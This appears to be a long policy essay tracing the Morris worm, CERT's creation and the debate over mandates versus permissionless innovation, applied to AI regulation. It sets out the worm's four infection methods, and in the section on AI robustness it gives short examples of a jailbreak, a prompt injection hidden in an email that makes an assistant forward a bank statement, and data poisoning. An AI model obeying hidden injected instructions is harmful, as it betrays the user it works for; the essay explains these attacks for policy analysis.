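# What government did in building computer security, and what that implies for AI

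## The internet of 1988, the Morris worm, and what robustness means for AI

Computer security means protecting computers and the data on them from people who have no right to use them. Public bodies and private firms have both worked on it since the late 1960s, and how much each contributed has become a question in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). People can manipulate AI systems into misbehaving, and policy writers disagree about whether the law should make developers fix this or leave them to find fixes by experiment. Both sides cite the early internet, particularly the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine on the night of 2 November 1988 and overloaded computers at universities and laboratories across the United States.

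### A research network with nobody in charge

The internet of 1988 was a tool for researchers, and there was no web yet. People sent electronic mail, moved files and ran jobs on distant supercomputers, generally for free if the government sponsored their research. The network had grown out of Arpanet, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up in 1969 as an experiment. In the 1970s DARPA supported work on the internet protocols, the common rules that let separate networks pass messages to one another. The National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted those rules for its six supercomputing centres in 1985 and a year later paid for a backbone to link them.

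After the worm, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, examined how the internet was run. Its 1989 report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, is still a good short description. The internet grew from just over 50 networks in late 1983 to more than 500 by the end of 1988. The number of host computers, the machines that run programs for users, rose from about 200 in 1982 to about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989.

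Five federal agencies operated research networks on the internet and helped pay for it: DARPA, the NSF, the Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. Universities, states and some private companies also paid. A White House science office study put federal funding at about $50 million in 1987, while an official at a technology consortium estimated that universities had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on local and regional networks. The two figures may not cover the same period, and GAO could not find out what industry had spent, but the money was mostly public and academic, and much of it was not federal.

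Nobody managed the internet as a whole. Each network ran itself, and each host site, such as a college campus or a federal laboratory, decided how much security its own computers needed. The early designers thought the sites were in the best position to judge, and DARPA saw its job as research, not as running a mature service. A DARPA official told GAO that this loose arrangement gave the internet the flexibility to grow. It also meant that researchers with no great interest in security often looked after the machines part-time.

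The Internet Activities Board, the technical group that oversaw the network's development, did not want much of this to change, even after the worm. In a January 1989 statement, reprinted in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), the board promised to look for technical and procedural protections. It also warned that security could be extremely expensive and could choke off the free flow of information that made the network useful. In the board's view, final responsibility lay with the users.

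### How the worm worked

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the program, and a federal jury later convicted him. Newspapers and GAO called it a virus, but it was a worm because it ran and spread on its own. A virus attaches itself to another program and needs that program to run.

It could infect only two makes of computer, Sun-3 workstations and VAX machines, and only if they used a version of the Unix operating system that came from the University of California, Berkeley. That was still a large target, since a Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet used some form of Unix. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, set out the cycle of infection in detail. In outline it went like this:

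1. A copy of the worm on one machine found a way to run a few commands on another.
2. Those commands wrote out a short program of 99 lines on the new machine, compiled it and started it.
3. The short program connected back to the machine it came from and fetched the main worm in two ready-made versions, one for Sun-3s and one for VAXes.
4. The new machine tried each version in turn. If one ran, the worm loaded itself into memory and deleted its files from the disk, so that there was little for an administrator to find.
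5. The new copy collected the names of other machines from system files and began again at the first step.

Everything depended on that first step, and the worm had four ways to manage it.

One was the debug mode in sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail on most Berkeley-type systems. With debug on, a sender could put a set of commands where the recipient's address belonged, and the receiving machine would run them. Testers found this useful, and many vendors and administrators left it on. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the account by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, reports that several people had told Berkeley during an earlier release that debug was on by default. Berkeley's next release still shipped that way, as did Sun's. Some sites, including MIT's own Project Athena, had turned it off themselves.

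The worm also got in through fingerd, a small program that reported to other machines who was logged in. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory for each incoming request and never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address the computer would go to when the current routine ended, replacing it with the address of instructions the worm had placed in its message. When the routine finished, the machine jumped to those instructions and opened a command line for the worm. This attack, now called a buffer overflow, worked only on VAXes. On a Sun, the same message only crashed the program.

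Passwords were too easy to guess. Unix stored every user's password in scrambled form, but in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm scrambled its own guesses in the same way and looked for matches, which left nothing in the security logs. It first tried no password, then the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's first and last names. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's online dictionary. According to Spafford, some sites reported that the worm broke more than half of their passwords.

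The worm's last method of spreading used trusted hosts. To save typing, a Unix user could list other machines from which to log in without a password. The worm read these lists and used them to reach other machines. When it had guessed someone's password, it also tried that password on the person's accounts elsewhere, since people tended to reuse passwords.

Machines ground to a halt because copies of the worm piled up on them. The worm was not designed to destroy anything, and one copy on one computer would have been hard to notice. Each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two, chosen at random, would mark itself to quit. But it went through a round of password guessing before quitting. One copy in seven skipped the check and never stopped, perhaps because Morris feared that administrators would run a decoy to make real copies shut down.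 Spafford thought these copies were the likely main cause of the overload. A machine that the worm had entered 70 times would hold about ten copies that would never quit, plus any others that had not yet quit.

Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on timing errors in the check itself. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, or if the machine was already slow, the check failed and the copies kept running. So an overloaded machine became worse at removing extra copies. Both causes probably contributed. At the University of Utah, the queue of programs waiting for the processor reached 100 within about an hour of the first infection, on a type of machine where fewer than ten was normal. Princeton's main computer crashed.

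### What it damaged

Berkeley programmers sent out a first fix for sendmail before six in the morning on 3 November, but it did not block the worm's other ways of getting in. Most sites were free of the worm within about two days, mainly through the work of university computer experts.

The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers. On the evening of 3 November, MIT staff told a visiting Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis called the 10 per cent "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts, and some then left out the explanation. As GAO pointed out, there is no reason to think that other sites had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. That figure deserves more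 trust because it rests on reports from more than one campus, but it is still an estimate, as no organisation had the job of counting infections.

The cost of the worm is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end looks too low, because GAO's own evidence includes reported losses of $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nearly all of the cost was staff time. The worm did not delete files, read private mail or plant anything for later use. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, compared three reconstructions of the code and judged it benign in intent.

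Experts told GAO that small changes would have made the worm far worse. It could have erased files, or altered them undetected for weeks. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) similarly credited the department's escape from "a major catastrophe" to a few talented people and to the nature of this particular program. The quick recovery does not prove that the system worked, because the attack was mild.

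### Five things a government can do

Arguments about this history often treat "government involvement" as a single thing. There are at least five, and they are quite different.

A government can pay for networks, research, or staff to answer the phone during an attack. DARPA and the NSF provided a great deal of such funding before 1988 without telling anyone how to secure a computer.

Government can coordinate by collecting reports, passing on warnings and getting the right people to talk to each other. During the Morris worm nobody had this role, and users did not know whom to tell. Within weeks DARPA had set up a response team, CERT, which could recommend actions but not order them.

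The government can refuse to buy anything that does not meet a standard. The best-known case is the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for grading the security of computer systems. A company that does not want to sell to the government can ignore such a standard.

Government can punish attackers. Congress had passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and 48 states had computer crime laws by the time GAO reported, but no federal prosecutor had yet tried a case about a worm or virus.

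Finally, government can impose a mandate, a legally binding duty on the people who make or run computers to meet some security requirement, whether or not anybody attacks them. GAO described no rule that obliged a vendor to ship sendmail with debug off, or a university to install a repair. The closest thing to a mandate in the records of the worm is an Army regulation, mentioned in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), that required every host to defend its own connection to the network. At the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which followed that regulation, the worm attacked only one or two hosts. This only suggests that a mandate can help, because the laboratory worked on weapons and was cautious anyway, and the regulation bound the Army's own staff, not private firms.

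These roles overlap in places. A purchasing standard can feel like a mandate when the government is a firm's biggest customer, and so can a condition on a research grant. But most of the argument depends on the distinction between requiring something and the other roles. Even if no law forced companies to secure the early internet, government may still have been involved in it, and public funding of the network doesn't prove that a mandate would have made it safer.

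### What robustness means for AI

AI robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. It differs from ordinary accuracy because a system can answer nearly every honest question correctly and still fail whenever someone tries to trick it.

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or take actions in response to input. Three kinds of attack on them come up most often.

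A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but give the recipe in dialogue when a user asks for a realistic scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice every step.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger's address. The assistant then forwards it. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

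Data poisoning happens before anybody uses the model. The attacker plants material in the data the model learns from to change how the model behaves. For example, a fraudster could put up hundreds of web pages that praise a worthless investment fund alongside some unusual phrase. If a developer includes those pages in its training data, the model may recommend the fund whenever the phrase appears in a question.

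Prompt injection resembles two of the flaws that the Morris worm exploited in 1988. Sendmail accepted commands where it should have accepted only an address, and fingerd let a stranger's message overwrite its own instructions. In the email example, too, the machine should only have read the text but instead followed it as instructions. Berkeley fixed fingerd by replacing the faulty input routine with one that checked the length of the input, which closed the hole. Developers of AI models have defences against all three attacks, but none is as complete.

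## Four readings of the same history

People who argue about AI policy have drawn at least four lessons from the early history of computer security. Some think the internet became safer because lawmakers left companies alone to protect it. Others think lawmakers missed the chance to build security in while the network was small. Several people who worked in the field remember mainly that government testing of computer products went badly. Historians of computing stress that the American military drove much of the early work. A person can accept more than one of these readings, and the debate gets confusing partly because people switch between them.

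### Leave it to the innovators

Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint (2025), in *Policymakers don’t need to reinvent the wheel for AI*, tell the story of the Morris worm as a success for companies working without regulators. Both are analysts at the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah. They wrote their newspaper column after Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, found that chatbots described him in hostile terms and that he could change the descriptions by inserting specific code, rewording the question, or putting flattering articles about himself online. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint call this a mild form of data poisoning, and they imagine somebody flooding the internet with false pages until models trained on them become unreliable.

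State lawmakers had already answered AI misinformation with hundreds of bills. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint think this is the wrong response, and 1988 is their evidence. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. After the Morris worm, lawmakers created no new regulatory mandates.
2. A cybersecurity industry emerged "nearly overnight" as developers began to sell protection.
3. That industry kept pace as attacks became more sophisticated.
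4. Manipulating an AI system is the same kind of problem.
5. Mandates would only slow the fix, because they push companies into rigid compliance with rules that will fall short of the next attack.

So government should let innovators experiment until they solve the problem.

The history is not quite consistent. One sentence describes an industry arising in response to the worm, but the next describes commercial antivirus software as already a growing business by late 1988. If the second is right, the worm did not create the industry. That may not hurt the argument much, since an industry that arose even earlier, with no rule to prompt it, would support it just as well. The third premise is weaker. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint point out that the security industry has become more robust, but it can also grow because attacks are getting worse.

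Microsoft had introduced Prompt Shields, a set of defences against manipulation, and OpenAI had added safety measures to ChatGPT. The column concedes that these measures do not protect language models completely, which a supporter could cite as an argument for mandates.

The fifth premise does not follow from the others. Even if security improved without mandates, it might have improved faster with them. To show that mandates slow improvement, you need a comparison with somewhere that had them.

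One reading comes from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, who has for years championed what he calls permissionless innovation. R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom* explains this as the idea that society thrives when innovators do not need prior approval, and Thierer contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, Thierer (2025) called the American model "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first", and blamed Europe's rules for its weak digital industry. He says Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, and he thinks the United States would not have led the world if fifty state computer bureaus had licensed every part of computing.

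That May, Thierer had told another House subcommittee that the American digital economy produced more than $4 trillion of gross output in 2022 and supported 8.9 million jobs. He also worries about small firms, which can't spread the cost of paperwork as large ones can. An entrepreneur in a garage might face hundreds of different regulatory definitions before selling anything. The venture capital firm a16z similarly calls the American internet "perhaps the best example" of permissionless innovation.

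This is a serious case about growth but a weaker one about security. Output and jobs measure the size of an industry, not how safe its products are, and Europe differs from the United States in many ways besides regulation. Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint's argument depends on the claim about security, which Thierer's figures cannot establish.

Thierer's rule also has an exception. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes the rule as allowing experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted law to deal with specific abuses. Someone could accept this rule and still want regulation of AI assistants that can access bank accounts, if they think the threat there is concrete enough. Thierer also lists existing remedies that would still apply to AI companies, including consumer protection law, civil rights law, recall powers and the law on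 defective products.

### How much did government stay out?

The innovation-first argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, government stayed out and private parties produced the security. In the weak version, government helped, perhaps a great deal, with money, coordination and prosecutions, but imposed no security duty on software makers.

Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint literally claim only the weak version, writing of progress "without regulatory intervention" and an absence of mandates. But they leave out DARPA's response team and the prosecution of Morris, so a reader who knew nothing else would come away believing the strong version. Thierer clearly holds the weak version on AI. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, to oversee the safety and security of the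 most advanced models, and he says Congress can give them more authority and money to do it. His main objection is to state law.

Eli Dourado, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made a serious case for the strong version in *Internet Security Without Law*. Two legal scholars, Lichtman and Posner, had argued that internet service providers should be liable for malicious software that travels over their networks. Dourado replied that providers already dealt with the problem through informal institutions, and did so more efficiently than liability would. In the abstract, which the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) carried, he even claims that these institutions do the job of a legal system by setting rules, punishing offenders and providing redress. For example, other providers may refuse to carry the traffic of one that shelters attackers.

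This is real security work that no legislature ordered. But it concerns network operators, not the makers of faulty software, and Dourado compares the informal system with only one alternative, liability for providers.

When Congress had more than a dozen cybersecurity bills before it, Dourado and Brito argued in *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?* that the owners of private networks know their own systems better than outsiders do and should have the greatest incentive to protect them. They concluded that regulators have nothing to correct unless the market is failing somewhere.

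Whether they are right about incentives depends on who an attack harms. If an infected computer attacks thousands of others while its owner notices only that it runs a bit slowly, most of the harm falls on strangers, which economists call an externality. The owner then has little reason to spend money on prevention. Something like this happened in 1988, when each infected campus became a base for attacks on the next. But a campus with a jammed computer suffered too, so it had some incentive to prevent attacks, but too little.

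### Do mandates slow the fix?

Four days after the Libertas column appeared, Vice President Vance also argued that mandates hold companies back, telling a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Abiri, a law professor, quotes and attacks the speech in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He thinks unclear liability paralyses companies more than clear rules do, and he cites environmental standards, which in his view helped to create Tesla.

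Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, and Afua Bruce argue in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025) that innovation in cybersecurity, too, flourished under oversight. Their main example is zero trust, a design in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. They say that NIST guidance shaped it and government purchasing spurred it on. But they also explain that cloud computing and remote work had made the old approach, which trusted anyone inside the network, unworkable. Engineers would have needed a replacement regardless of the rules, so the example supports their case less than they suggest.

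A British case is harder for the innovation-first side to explain. Ciaran Martin founded the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body, and ran it for its first years. In a 2025 interview on Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he recalled that around 2018 telecoms companies asked the government for binding rules. Until then, officials had only asked them to take expensive measures voluntarily. Company boards wanted to know whether they had to spend the money and whether their competitors were spending it too, and a rule would let executives answer yes to both. The companies insisted on helping to write the rules. This is one official's memory of one industry, but in this case the firms themselves thought a mandate would speed things up. Martin is wary of mandates in general, and warned that a long list of impossibly high standards shuts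 out new entrants and that heavy rules could throttle small businesses.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build up their ability to regulate AI, yet they grant that the hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They think regulators are bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to undo. But they also think people who would leave AI to the market usually assume, without saying so, that AI won't become very powerful. If it becomes a military technology comparable to nuclear fission, they argue, some regulation is certain, and a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. This is a good objection to the strong version but not to the weak one, since Winter and Bullock also want to avoid heavy rules for now.

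American politics moved both toward and away from AI regulation during 2026. In March, Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praised the Trump administration's proposed AI framework for its light touch and its reliance on existing law. By the end of May, a Washington Examiner commentary, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), was complaining that the administration had begun to back away from the framework and that some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug.

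### The missed window

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in response the following June, uses the internet as a case study in path dependence, the way early choices limit later ones because so much has come to depend on them.

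On one reading, the government developed the internet for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its early design choices suited isolated systems better than an interconnected network. One early warning was a 1976 article in a computing journal, which documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and explained that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. Policymakers kept responding to individual incidents without changing the underlying structure.

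No regulatory framework existed to deal with the Morris worm, so the courts handled it by default. They could punish Morris but couldn't repair the weaknesses his program had exposed. The internet then became a commercial network, and by 2002 a study for DARPA and the Air Force listed commercial service providers, network companies, content firms and copyright holders among those with a stake in it. Changing the internet's foundations had become harder because it now meant dealing with all of them.

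Bommasani and colleagues conclude that there is an opportunity to act on AI now that may not last. They favour transparency requirements, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but do not back any particular bill. They admit that AI differs from the internet in important ways, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

The historical section is less accurate than the rest of the report. It calls Morris's program the world's first computer worm, but John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox had described their own worm programs in a 1982 article. It says the worm compromised 5 to 10 per cent of the internet, but the Harvard researcher's count works out at about 2 to 5 per cent. The most striking error is in the cost of the missed opportunity, which Bommasani and colleagues put at "millions of dollars annually". In the next sentence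 they put losses to consumers at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which is between $270 billion and $1.2 trillion a year for an economy of about $30 trillion.

These errors are easy to correct. A more serious problem is that the worm is a poor example of lock-in. None of the four ways it got into computers was part of the internet's basic protocols, and programmers closed the holes in sendmail and fingerd within days. Email would have been a better example. The early mail system had no way to prove who had sent a message, and forged senders are still a nuisance because everybody's mail depends on the old rules.

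Bommasani and colleagues also don't name a rule that policymakers could have adopted around 1988 but didn't. The federal government was paying for much of the network, so it could have attached security conditions to its grants without a new law. It is less clear whether anyone then knew how to write conditions that would have worked.

Martin also regrets that the internet's builders didn't have security in mind, which he says stayed broadly true into the 2000s. For newer technology, including applied AI, he thinks governments can publish the outline of a standard early and give companies time to prepare for it.

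### Testing that disappointed

Governments tried to set computer security standards early, but Stewart Baker, a lawyer who was general counsel of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in the early 1990s, thinks the results were poor. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 paper for Microsoft, he starts in the 1960s. Before then, a computer was a large machine in a locked room. Time-sharing then let several people use one computer at roughly the same time, so defence and intelligence agencies had to ask how to keep classified data from ordinary users.

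Many experts were sure that the way to secure computers was to set standards and then test systems against them. Baker says this is still the closest thing anyone has to an answer, and that it has been "at best a partial success". He attributes the failures largely to politics and policy, not just to difficult engineering, and he expects AI safety standards to succeed and fail in similar ways.

Microsoft published eight case studies on testing in other fields, including Baker's. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview by two Microsoft staff, reports his point that early test designs carry the "DNA" of the moment that produced them. The experts agreed that such designs are difficult to scale down or undo. The overview also distinguishes two ways of using tests. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must pass strict tests before anyone may use them,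 while cybersecurity relies more on tests that identify risks, because the systems and their surroundings keep changing. Microsoft has an interest in how AI is tested because it sells AI products that either kind of test would cover, but Baker's complaint is much older than the AI debate.

Others unconnected to that project had reached similar conclusions. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, looked back at the Orange Book and later efforts and found comprehensive security standards still elusive. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, calls its history a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate security. Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that NIST's software standards became too loose rather than too rigid, turning into open-ended frameworks that permit nearly anything.

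Martin adds that nobody is good at measuring whether security works. When a company board asks how much risk a new tool will remove, the security chief usually can't say. Martin would let standards and tests take an organisation 80 or 90 per cent of the way and leave the rest to judgement.

Baker offers no better method than standards and tests, so this isn't an argument for leaving everything to the market. It does conflict with the Californian advice. Bommasani and colleagues agree with Baker that early choices stick, but they infer that governments should act early, while Baker sees this as a reason to worry about what governments choose first.

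The worry became practical in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. According to AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up With AI?*, the final order cut the voluntary testing period to 30 days after objections that testing would slow the country in its competition with China. The NSA takes part in the work, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the use of a classified benchmark.

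### Public money came first

The fourth group focuses less on rules than on where the knowledge came from. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's concern with computer security to the same time-sharing machines that Baker describes. That concern led to two ideas central to the field. One was the security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to reach data. If the core is small enough, people can examine all of it and perhaps prove mathematically that it works. The other was the Bell–LaPadula model, which sets precise rules for handling secrets. A program may not read information above its clearance or write information down to a lower level, where somebody without clearance could read it.

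DARPA, which usually gets the credit for the internet, was not the only source of government money for computer security research. Bill Ricker once worked on computer security at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Ricker (2026) recalls in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, that other branches of the Defense Department largely funded the research on trusted systems. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues more generally in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that public agencies took many of the early risks behind technologies that companies later sold, including the internet.

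Martin gives the more recent example of his centre, which paid companies for "spectacularly good technical work that the market wouldn't provide". He says committees that met to talk about partnership achieved much less.

People who stress public funding have a strong reply to the claim that government stayed out. They have almost no reply to the weak version of innovation-first, because paying for research is not a mandate. The state may also have paid for a great deal of knowledge without paying for the kind that ordinary internet users turned out to need. The military was worried about secrets, and the Bell–LaPadula model deals only with who may learn what. It has no rule against a program that jams the machines, as the Morris worm did.

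### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is tolerable for the sake of growth. But a good part of it concerns things that either happened or didn't:

1. **Coordination.** Did companies organise the defence against attacks after 1988, or did public bodies? The strong version of innovation-first fails if it was mostly public bodies.
2. **Money.** Who paid for the research and for the first security products? If the government was the main funder and the first customer, then the industry did not appear overnight.
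3. **Prosecution.** Did criminal law deter attackers or make anyone's software safer? Thierer relies on existing law to deal with harms, while Bommasani and colleagues regard the courts as a slow and piecemeal substitute for rules.
4. **Purchasing and testing.** Did the Orange Book and its successors produce better products, or mainly cost and delay? Baker and Stewart Gloster would give very different answers.
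5. **Rules.** Where governments did require security, did it improve? And did other rules, such as limits on exporting encryption, keep protection away from people who wanted it?
6. **The market.** Did security keep pace with attacks, or did the industry grow while its customers became less safe?
7. **The comparison with AI.** Is manipulating a model enough like breaking into a computer for any of this history to apply?

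## Who coordinated the response to attacks

University programmers did most of the work of responding to the worm in its first days, with help by phone from two DARPA officials. Governments became much more involved afterwards.

### The first week

The first reports of the worm came at about nine in the evening, Eastern time, on Wednesday 2 November. GAO found that many sites had the same trouble by ten. Administrators disconnected all but one or two of their machines from the internet, keeping those online to study the worm and hear from colleagues. Disconnecting protected the sites but also cut people off from news of the fixes.

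At about half past three on Thursday morning, a friend of Morris's at Harvard posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list, with correct instructions for stopping the worm. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the message got stuck in the jammed network, and most readers saw it more than a day late, when they no longer needed it.

After their early-morning sendmail fix, Berkeley's programmers posted a patch for fingerd on network bulletin boards late on Thursday night. By Friday evening most sites were clear of the worm. Sun reportedly published a fix within five days. Some sites still had not reconnected their computers almost a month later.

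Responders wasted a good deal of effort. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and had no Unix expert on site to tell them which to trust. Harvard researchers complained that they could not coordinate with other sites that had the same problem. Spafford, at Purdue, concluded that people had duplicated each other's work and been slow to share what they learned.

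On Tuesday 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the worm attack. They concluded that computer scientists, mainly at universities, had analysed and removed the worm, and that government staff had played a small part. They also asked for a central place to report problems and get solutions. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) likewise credits "an informal network of Internet users and administrators".

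The government played a small part. Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two DARPA researchers, were finishing work on 2 November when calls started to come in from across the country. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, they spent the next 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT. This account relies partly on Scherlis's memory more than 25 years later, and he may remember DARPA's role as larger than it was because he helped to create CERT. The account is consistent with the post-mortem, though. The people who understood the code were at the universities, and DARPA was an obvious place to call because it had paid for much of the network.

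### Who paid the people who wrote the fixes

The Berkeley programmers belonged to the Computer Systems Research Group, which existed because of DARPA. Many of the agency's research centres had ageing computers, and the largest cost of replacing them was moving research software to new machines, according to *DARPA Support*, a chapter in a history of Berkeley Unix. A standard version of Unix would reduce that cost. In 1980 DARPA funded Berkeley to develop one, and Bob Fabry founded the group, according to a chronology at the Online Archive of California. UC Berkeley's *Accomplishments of the Berkeley UNIX Project* also mentions a DARPA contract that had supported most members of the computer science division at one time or another.

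It is less clear who was funding the group in the week of the worm. *For BSD Unix, It's Sayonara* (Levitt and Schuman, 1992) reports that DARPA cut off its funding in 1988, when computer makers became strongly interested in developing Unix themselves. After that, the group relied on grants from Hewlett-Packard, Cray Research and the Open Software Foundation, an industry consortium, and NASA's Ames Research Center was another major sponsor. The article doesn't give the month of the cutoff, so in November DARPA's money may have just run out or been about to.

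In *Berkeley UNIX Project Funding Proposal*, a draft from early December, McKusick, Karels and colleagues (1988) asked DARPA for another year of support and used the worm as one of their arguments. They admitted that they had until then taken "a passive approach" to security, fixing holes that users reported but not looking for others. They proposed a complete audit of the system's utility programs and offered at least two people for the emergency team that DARPA was planning.

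The fixes came from a public university team built up over eight years with federal money. Nobody in government ordered the fixes, and no security company sold them. Unlike most vendors, which kept their source code secret, the team gave its users the source code, the human-readable form of a program, so a good administrator could repair a machine without waiting for the manufacturer.

In 1992 the group was about to close because neither companies nor the university would fund it permanently. Evi Nemeth, a Unix security expert at the University of Colorado, thought she could carry on some of the research for about $700,000. She hoped companies would pay at first, so that her team could show DARPA it could do the job, but she did not want to "constantly hustle for money".

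### The team with no authority

After the worm, Scherlis wrote a memo to the head of DARPA recommending a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They agreed to put the team at the institute, which was already a federally funded research centre under a Defense Department contract. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, in December. Claims Journal gives the date as 6 December, but a surviving copy of the announcement is dated the 13th.

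The centre had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. It had three functions:

1. to coordinate the response in an emergency, whether a real attack or only a rumour of one;
2. to be the place where people sent and received information about flaws and fixes;
3. to encourage prevention and make users more aware of security.

CERT could recommend repairs but could not make anyone install them, and its staff knew they would have to earn the trust of the sites they advised. In its announcement of CERT, DARPA (1988) reasoned that computers and networks were too varied for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in-house. CERT's job was therefore to find the right experts quickly and connect them with the victims. DARPA also called CERT a prototype for teams in other computing communities.

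On the night CERT was announced, a federal laboratory on the West Coast called to report a break-in that took ten days to deal with. By March 1990 CERT had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research, and it answered the phone day and night. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT* (1990) adds that staff sometimes told a site about an intrusion before its own administrators had noticed. Most incidents happened because passwords were weak or nobody had installed known fixes. CERT could advise on both, but someone at the site had to act on the advice.

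DARPA expected to pay for CERT for three to five years, until internet users valued it enough for other funding to take over. Thirty-eight years later it still depends on the federal government, although the sponsor has changed. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security set up a national team, US-CERT, in partnership with the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh. The center's website for reporting software flaws, *VINCE*, now carries the line "Sponsored by CISA", referring to Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

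The amount of CERT's funding is harder to trace than its sponsors because CERT is one unit of an institute that does a lot of other government work. CERT's workload has grown faster than its staff. President Trump's executive order on AI of June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models were finding. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, started in mid-July under the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, and it relies on VINCE for its reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT does not have the money for enough analysts, and that reports could wait for weeks or months.

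### A recommendation nobody followed

GAO welcomed CERT in its 1989 report but thought it was not enough. CERT could not set policy, and several agencies were setting up their own teams, which might duplicate each other's work. GAO wanted a single "security focal point" for the whole internet.

GAO recommended that the President's science adviser set up a group of the federal agencies that funded the research networks. The group would provide security policy and coordination across the internet, with input from users, software vendors, NIST and the NSA. GAO thought, for example, that such a group could set policy on fixing software holes better than hundreds of separate sites could. It didn't propose giving the group power over vendors, so even this proposal would not have created a mandate in the sense used here.

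GAO later recorded the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". The science adviser's office did not intend to follow it, and said that any action would depend on a bill to create a National Research and Education Network. Congress passed a law for that network in 1991, but GAO had already closed the file. This supports the view that policymakers missed a chance, because Congress's own auditors proposed a specific step when the internet had about 60,000 host computers, and the White House declined to take it.

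### From one team to hundreds

The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 1989. It served more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, some of them classified. Besides responding to emergencies, it planned to train staff and keep a database of problems and fixes. The Defense Communications Agency opened another centre for users of the military's unclassified network. The National Research Council pointed out in 1991 that none of these teams had yet faced an emergency as big as the worm.

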